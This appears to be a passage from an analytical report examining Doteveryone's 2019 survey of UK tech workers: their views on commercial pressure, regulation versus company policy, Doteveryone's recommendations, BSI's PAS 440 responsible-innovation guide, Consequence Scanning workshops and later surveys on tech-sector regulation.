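Respondents most often named revenue and growth as the greatest barrier to considering consequences, but only 15% did so.

Commercial pressure was blamed by 23% of AI workers and 30% of leavers. The leavers' figure represents about 16 of 53 people, and the usual formula gives it a margin of error of 12 points, or a range of roughly 18% to 42%. Leavers probably did blame commercial pressure more often than other tech workers did, but the sample is too small to support a figure as exact as "twice as likely".

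AI workers were also more likely to say that the greatest barrier was a lack of interest, either their own or their colleagues' (15%, against 8% overall). This is compatible with the 81% who wanted more opportunity to assess impacts, because the two groups need not overlap, and some people in both may have meant their colleagues' lack of interest.

Miller and Coldicutt say that most tech workers see no conflict between financial success and responsible practice, because nearly two-thirds "do not agree" that considering consequences will stifle innovation and growth. More than a third therefore did agree. If the nearly two-thirds include people who neither agreed nor disagreed, only some of them rejected the idea.

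### Two questions about regulation

Doteveryone asked workers whether the tech sector had too much or too little regulation. Of those surveyed, 45% said too little and, according to Packt Hub, 14% said too much. The other 41% thought the amount was about right or had no opinion. People early in their careers were the most likely to want more regulation. More people said too little than too much in almost every sector, job role and age group.

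In a separate question, respondents chose which of several mechanisms had "the most potential" to make technology professionals consider the consequences of their work. Government regulation was the most common choice. Only 2%, or about 20 people, chose a voluntary commitment, such as a Hippocratic oath for technologists. Because respondents could pick only one option, this figure doesn't show how many of the others thought an oath was a good second choice and how many thought it was useless.

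Miller and Coldicutt write that "the largest proportion" chose regulation, but they do not give the share in the text. The caption under their chart for this question gives a base of 53, the number of leavers, so the chart may not describe the whole sample.

Regulation could have come first with a small share. Doteveryone's publications mention five alternatives to it: company leadership, company policies, industry standards, professional accreditation and a voluntary commitment. If those were all the options and everyone chose one, the 98% who did not choose a voluntary commitment were divided among regulation and the other four, and anything above about 20% could have come first. Regulation probably did not have a majority, because Doteveryone rounded 59% up to "almost two-thirds" elsewhere and would surely have written "most" if more than half had chosen regulation.

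The question also measured what people thought would work, which is different from what they wanted. A worker could believe that regulation was the most effective option and still not want it, but Miller and Coldicutt call it the "preferred mechanism".

FStech confused two survey questions when it reported that almost 45% of tech workers had said regulation was the preferred way to make sure companies considered their effects on society. That figure is the share who thought there was too little regulation. The mistake is understandable, because Doteveryone's launch post calls regulation the preferred method and gives the 45% in the next sentence, but never gives the share who preferred regulation.

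### Did workers prefer regulation or company policy?

AI workers chose company policies, rather than regulation, as the most effective mechanism. Senior managers and leavers also put more weight on internal resources than tech workers overall. Senior managers have a reason to believe in company policies, since they often write them. AI workers may have doubted that lawmakers could keep up with their field.

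The leavers are harder to explain, because they were also the most likely to blame revenue and growth. They may have thought that a proper policy would have restrained their old employer, or that nothing outside the company could have. There were only 53 of them, so each person accounts for about two percentage points, and a few different answers could have changed the order of the options.

Philip Virgo, who lectured on professionalism in IT in the early 1980s, drew a very different conclusion from Doteveryone's. In Computer Weekly's *Are you proud or ashamed to work in IT?*, he wrote that workers wanted to be engaged with company policies "far more than outside regulatory" ones. He added that AI workers were less likely than others to think regulation was too light, and that they seemed to have little or no faith in regulators.

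Virgo's reading fits the AI workers' preference for company policies, but he extends it to everyone, and the sample as a whole put regulation first. The best argument for his reading is that support for company action may have been divided between two options, company leadership and company policies, which together might have beaten regulation. But a preference for company policy doesn't show that AI workers had no faith in regulators. Virgo also criticised the big online companies, calling their failure to enforce their own conditions of service unforgivable, and complained that government had not yet introduced regulation that was fit for purpose.

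The trade association techUK emphasised internal processes. Its deputy chief executive called them "often very effective" based on the 79% resolution rate, although that figure also covers concerns taken outside the company. Omidyar Network thought the report highlighted how much values-led leadership, culture and processes mattered to tech workers. Its lesson for Silicon Valley was that companies could struggle to recruit and keep staff if their leaders ignore the consequences of their technologies. Omidyar Network's short summary did not mention regulation. Doteveryone had already been campaigning for better regulation before the survey.

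The results give all of them some support, because a worker can want both a stricter law and a better company policy. Doteveryone's strongest case is for the narrow claim that many more people wanted additional regulation than wanted less. The claim that workers preferred regulation to everything else depends on a percentage that the report's text omits.

### What Doteveryone recommended

Miller and Coldicutt made five recommendations to businesses and one to government. The first was that companies should have transparent processes for staff to raise concerns. They also backed a proposal by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that companies protect whistleblowers, conscientious objectors and staff who organise. Seven years later, Google DeepMind's staff were still asking for a right to refuse projects.

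The second was to invest in training, time and resources, with industry groups such as techUK publicising the available courses. The third was to adopt industry-wide standards and to support the one that BSI was drafting. The third is hard to reconcile with the executive summary, where Doteveryone tells the industry to stop drafting voluntary codes, since a standard that no law requires is also voluntary.

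The report says companies should also work with government on "practical regulation". It warns that an industry that fails to show its commitment to responsible technology will probably get rules that are less sympathetic to its needs. Earlier, the report presents regulation as the workers' favourite solution, but here it also uses regulation as a threat to make companies behave.

The last recommendation to businesses was to rethink professional development and consider certification and compulsory training, but according to Virgo's article, professional bodies cannot afford the legal costs of enforcing their codes of conduct. In a 2025 YouGov survey of over 2,000 UK adults, 85% agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a public register, according to the Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new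 BCS report* (2025). The tech workers might have been less enthusiastic. BCS, the professional body that published the findings, already registers IT professionals, so it would benefit from such a rule.

The report's only recommendation to government was to provide incentives for responsible innovation and make them part of its industrial strategy. Miller and Coldicutt cite as a precedent the regulatory sandbox in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, helps companies develop new products. Packt Hub noted that the recommendation differed from "the continuing mantra of regulation".

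The choice is surprising because workers had put regulation first, a finding the recommendations do not mention. Elsewhere the report urges policymakers to act on the appetite for regulation, and it mentions the government's plans on online harms and a review of competition in digital markets. Doteveryone had also published separate proposals, *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, so it may have thought it had already made that case.

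### The BSI guide

BSI's guide took effect on 31 March 2020 as PAS 440. BSI can produce a PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, faster than a full British Standard, usually in 9 to 12 months.

The guide did not come from the survey. BSI explains that Innovate UK, the innovation agency, saw the need for a framework but first wanted evidence of demand, so BSI interviewed 48 leading innovators, most of whom liked the idea. Innovate UK then paid for the guide, and Joyce Tait of the Innogen Institute at Edinburgh University wrote it, according to Innogen's *Responsible Innovation Standard*. Doteveryone was not among the 13 organisations on the steering group, and the bibliography omits its survey. Doteveryone may have contributed through a wider review panel, whose members the guide does not name.

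BSI's *Responsible innovation* (2020) asks companies to examine their general conduct and then each new product. For each product, the company lists possible effects on society, health and the environment in a table, discusses them internally and with outsiders, and records what it will do about each one. It repeats this process as development continues. If the likely harm is serious enough, the company "should consider not going ahead" with the product as originally conceived.

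One of the guide's questions is how employees can report risks or biases and what happens to their reports, which is close to what Doteveryone wanted from its first recommendation. The guide also lists being a more attractive employer as a benefit to companies, and Doteveryone had made much the same business case.

But the guide is not binding. It is guidance, not a British Standard, and its terms don't allow anyone to claim compliance with it. A worker whose employer ignored it could show a manager the relevant page but could not accuse the company of breaking a rule.

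Innogen's *PAS 440* (2020) reports more than 2,700 downloads of the guide by December 2020. That is a reasonable start for a free document, though many people download guides they never use. Business in the Community (2020), a charity that promotes responsible business, drew on the guide for its own report that September. The guide was due for review at least every two years, but BSI's catalogue still listed the 2020 version as current in 2025.

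### Doteveryone's own method

Consequence Scanning, a workshop for product teams, lasted longer than the think tank that devised it. Doteveryone premiered it at the January 2019 launch of TechTransformed, so it also predates the survey. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* tells teams to hold the workshop when they first think of a product, when they plan its development and when they create new features. The team answers three questions:

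- What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature?
- Which positive consequences do we want to focus on?
- Which consequences do we want to mitigate?

A team adding endless scrolling to an app, for instance, might list more time spent in the app as an intended consequence and lost sleep as an unintended one. It would then make someone responsible for addressing the lost sleep and add that work to its normal task list.

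Such a workshop gives staff an opportunity to think about impacts during working hours, which 63% of tech workers said they wanted, but it does not change who makes the final decision. The engineer in Widder and colleagues' study who found an error in a crane simulation could have raised it there and probably had it fixed. The engineer at the payday lender objected to the company's whole business and would still have objected after a workshop.

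When Doteveryone closed in 2020, the Open Data Institute took over TechTransformed and said it looked forward to developing it further. Salesforce, the American business software company, teaches Consequence Scanning in an online course and says it uses the method itself. It later expanded the idea into workshops it calls "Build with Intention". These are the company's own descriptions of its work, and they do not show whether the workshops have stopped a harmful product.

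### Little sign of the survey in Parliament

The survey seems to have had no comparable effect on policy. Doteveryone's founder, Lane-Fox, did not mention it when she spoke in a House of Lords debate on trade unions in July 2019, two months after its publication, although it would have been relevant. In *Trade Unions Debate*, Lane-Fox (2019) cited the think tank's research on people who use services such as Uber, argued that gig workers should be able to take their work records from one platform to another, and called for a stronger union movement with better digital skills.

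Doteveryone's *Annual Review 2018/19* (2019) says the organisation's proposals on regulation had influenced policy in the UK and Europe. It also lists research on public attitudes and practical methods for responsible innovation among its recent achievements, but not the survey of tech workers.

### What later surveys found

Two American surveys soon found strong support for regulation among people in technology. Fortune's *Majority of tech employees and potential founders say big tech needs more regulation* (2020) reported that most respondents to a 2020 survey by the venture capital firm Index Ventures held that view. The main worry was the use of private information for 30% and data security for 26%. Index Ventures invests in start-ups, some of which would gain from tighter rules on their largest competitors. Employees of smaller companies may also find it easy to support rules that apply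 only to other companies.

ITPro's *Tech employees think big tech is too powerful* reports that a 2021 survey by the technology news site Protocol found that 73% of tech workers thought the government should regulate AI, while 9% disagreed and 18% were neutral. This does not mean that support for regulation had risen from Doteveryone's 45%, because someone who thought the existing rules were about right could agree that the government should regulate AI but would not have been among the 45%.

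The British trade union Prospect surveyed just over 250 tech workers in August 2025, most of them its own members. In its *Tech Workers Survey, Autumn 2025* (2025), 27% agreed that their employer had effective AI governance systems and 44% disagreed. Most (68%) said their employer encouraged them to use AI, and 74% thought its use threatened the quality of the sector's work. One respondent wanted legislation to stop the UK becoming "a Wild West".

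Prospect urges caution because 250 people is a small sample, even of the 3,000 members in its tech branch. Union members may also be more critical of their employers than other workers. But the sample had too many people from large companies, which are more likely to have formal governance, so a better balance of employers might have produced a figure below 27%.

That 27% measures something different from the 29% of Doteveryone's respondents who had turned to company policy, though the two figures are close. The 2019 figure counts people who had used a policy, whether or not it was any good, while the 2025 figure counts people who thought their employer governed AI effectively.
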